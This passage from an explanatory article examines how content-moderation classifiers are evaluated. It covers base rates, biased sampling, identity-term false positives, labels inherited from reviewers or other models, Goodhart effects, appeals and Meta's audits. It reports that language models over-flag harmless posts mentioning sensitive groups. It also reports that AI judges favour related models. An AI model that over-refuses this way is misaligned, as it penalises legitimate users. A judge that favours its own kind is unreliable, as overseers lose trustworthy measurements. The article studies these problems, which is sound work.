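| Posts | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |

About 91% of the flags are wrong (999 of 1,094). On a benchmark where half the posts broke the rules, about 99% of the same system's flags would be right.

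To match Meta's rate of 91% correct on these 100,000 posts, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 10,000. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless posts is far too small to measure such a low rate, since a system that met this standard would usually wrongly flag none of them.

Reviewing flagged posts a second time makes removals more accurate. If a reviewer confirms 95% of the real violations among them and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless posts, about 64% of the resulting removals will be correct. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. A second model trained on the classifier's decisions might confirm nearly all of them, including the wrong ones.

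Looking only at flagged posts also misses the violations that nobody flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how researchers at Pinterest measure the share of views that go to posts breaking a policy. They take a random sample of views every day but include more of the posts that look risky or that many people see. The sample can still give an unbiased estimate if each post is weighted to offset its chance of selection, so that a post with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much.

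### When a group's name counts as an insult

A classifier can also score well by learning a shortcut. According to a casebook on H2O, a site for open law textbooks, Engadget reported in 2017 that Google's Perspective API rated "I am a black sex worker" as highly toxic and gave a similar rating to "people will die if they kill Obamacare".

The way researchers collect toxic comments helps explain such ratings. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that no more than 3% of tweets are harmful, so a random sample would contain mostly harmless ones. Researchers therefore often search for hateful words or heated topics. Suppose the word "gay" appears in 200 of the comments they find, and 150 of those are abusive. A model that treats the word as a sign of abuse will be right about those comments 75% of the time. It will do equally well on a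 test drawn from the same collection, so the score won't reveal that the model is relying on the word.

Overall error rates won't reveal whether a classifier is reacting to a group's name. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 harmless comments mention gay people, and a classifier wrongly flags half of those and 1% of the others. Overall, it wrongly flags only 1.5% of the harmless comments. The measures that Garg and colleagues list include an AUC calculated only from harmless comments that mention a group and toxic comments that don't. A low value means that the classifier is reacting to the group's name.

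Jigsaw's researchers tested for the problem by putting the names of different groups into otherwise identical sentences. They reduced it by adding harmless comments about those groups to the training data, so that a group's name predicted abuse less strongly. A later dataset, ToxiGen, applied a similar principle on a larger scale, with 274,000 machine-written toxic and harmless statements balanced across groups. But Garg and colleagues warn that some methods of removing bias just move it elsewhere.

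The problem hasn't disappeared with language models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google researchers, cites a 2025 study in which models still flagged harmless statements that mentioned sensitive groups. The same model could also call a sentence harmful or neutral depending on the wording of the prompt. Another study in the survey found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 flagged too much as abusive, while some other models flagged too little. Those models are several generations old, so it's unclear how serious the problem is in the models platforms use now.

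A platform can test with fairly little work whether a model flags harmless sentences because they mention gay people. It could take 200 plainly harmless sentences, such as "As a gay man, I'll use this lane every day", replace "gay" with "tall", and compare how often the model flags each version. The test works only on sentences that are harmless whichever group they name, because a joke about tall people may be acceptable when the same joke about gay people isn't.

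### Grading a model on inherited labels

Meta trained its models on past decisions by human reviewers, so if the same reviewers also labelled the test data, the models would score higher for repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

Suppose a policy allows posts that quote an insult in order to condemn it, but reviewers have been removing them. A test of 1,000 posts includes 100 of this kind. Model A, which learned from past decisions, removes all 100, while Model B follows the policy and keeps them. On the other 900 posts, each model matches both the reviewers and the policy 95% of the time.

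| | Match with past decisions | Match with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| Model B | 85.5% | 95.5% |

A company that tested only against past decisions would choose the wrong model.

Labels written by other models cause a similar problem, which Kath and colleagues call circular bias. A model that learned to be cautious about sensitive subjects will label too many posts as abusive, and a classifier trained on its labels will learn to do the same. If the same model also labels the test posts, these mistakes will be counted as correct. Kath and colleagues argue for this mainly from known biases in models' labels, but research outside moderation provides more direct evidence. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases.

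AI labels can be useful for training. In one study covered by the Google survey, a majority vote of three language models produced 48,330 labels for bias in news articles. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as ones trained on experts' labels, and better than the models that had supplied the labels. A majority vote can cancel out one model's errors, but not a bias that all three share. The unanimous labels in ContentBench have the same limitation, as do the mostly AI-written labels used to test CoPE, so the designer needs some test labels from people.

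Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* mentions research in which moderators were more likely to accept wrong explanations when a language model had written them fluently. This is another reason for people to label posts before seeing a model's opinion. They still need to check the model's explanation afterwards, because it can reach the right verdict for different reasons.

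The same risk applies to a platform's measurements of its own success. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content people see. Its next enforcement report showed that the share of Facebook views going to nudity and sexual activity had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months. Meta credited language models with finding posts that earlier methods had missed. The improvement may well be real, but if similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, they will miss the same kinds of nudity in both steps. Having people label a few thousand randomly chosen views would show how much the models miss.

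### When the score becomes the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. In moderation, both the people who write posts and the people who build classifiers can cause this.

Suppose that 100 abusive posts appear on the town's forum each week and a new classifier catches 90. The people who write 40 of these posts notice that it reacts to "parasite" and switch to a code word that it doesn't detect. The classifier now misses those 40 posts and catches 90% of the other 60, which is 54 posts. It still scores 90% on the benchmark because the posts there haven't changed.

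The classifier would also flag fewer posts if those authors dropped the insult and wrote that the councillors had ignored the shopkeepers, but that change would improve the forum. To tell improvement from evasion, someone has to read a sample of the posts that the classifier now lets through.

Kath and colleagues describe a "safety paradox" in which better defences lead to more sophisticated attacks. Language models also make it easy to produce many variations on an abusive message, but they help defenders too. One method in the survey lets a model look up terms in a database of known slurs and stereotypes, so a platform can add a new code word without retraining the model. Meta gives the changing tactics of drug sellers and scammers as one reason for using more AI.

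Classifiers can also fit a benchmark too closely if their builders try hundreds of versions and keep whichever scores highest. Training on one kind of post can similarly make a classifier fit that kind too closely. According to the Google survey, models trained on standard social media data, such as Jigsaw's, did poorly on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, where people often use elaborate role-play instead of open abuse.

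A designer can detect improvement that is specific to the benchmark by having people label a fresh set of posts every month. If a system's score rises from 80% to 90% on the published benchmark but only from 80% to 82% on similar fresh posts, most of the improvement doesn't carry over to the fresh posts.

Companies can also distort their own measures. A platform could raise the share of its removals that are correct by removing only the most blatant posts and leaving everything else up. This is harder to hide if the platform also reports how much rule-breaking content people still see. Meta publishes both figures.

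### Appeals and outside audits

Appeals regularly give a platform posts to check, but these posts aren't representative. Appeals reveal wrongful removals but not missed threats, and people can't appeal if they don't know that the platform has been hiding their posts.

The share of appeals that succeed is also easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly, and users appeal 60 of the wrongful removals and 100 of the correct ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 60 of the 160 decisions, or 38%. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the one that removed the posts might reverse only five, or 3%. The platform would then appear to make fewer mistakes because its appeals process was worse. It could avoid this by having people who haven't seen the earlier decisions review a random sample of removals, including ones that nobody appealed.

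Outside auditors can check whether a company's figures are sound. In 2019, independent experts assessed whether Facebook's moderation figures were accurate and meaningful, after receiving confidential details of how the company sampled and labelled violations, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), an auditor warned that different acceptable methods can produce "materially different measurements".

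In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that were of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which had affected how they labelled the samples. An auditor could confirm that Meta had calculated both figures correctly and still not know which set of labels was better.

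Audits also need repeating because the software changes. The Google survey cites a 2023 study in which Perspective's scores changed enough over time to alter researchers' rankings of other models.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has also argued for continual testing. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* asked companies to check how their systems perform for the users most at risk. On 1 October 2026, the Board opened research on language models in moderation, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked the public how these models compare with human reviewers and older classifiers, how well they handle languages with little training data, when they should pass a case to a person, and how companies should handle appeals and audits.

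The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to find out which posts and languages the 13% figure is based on. Outsiders will be able to check this only if the Board's report includes those details.
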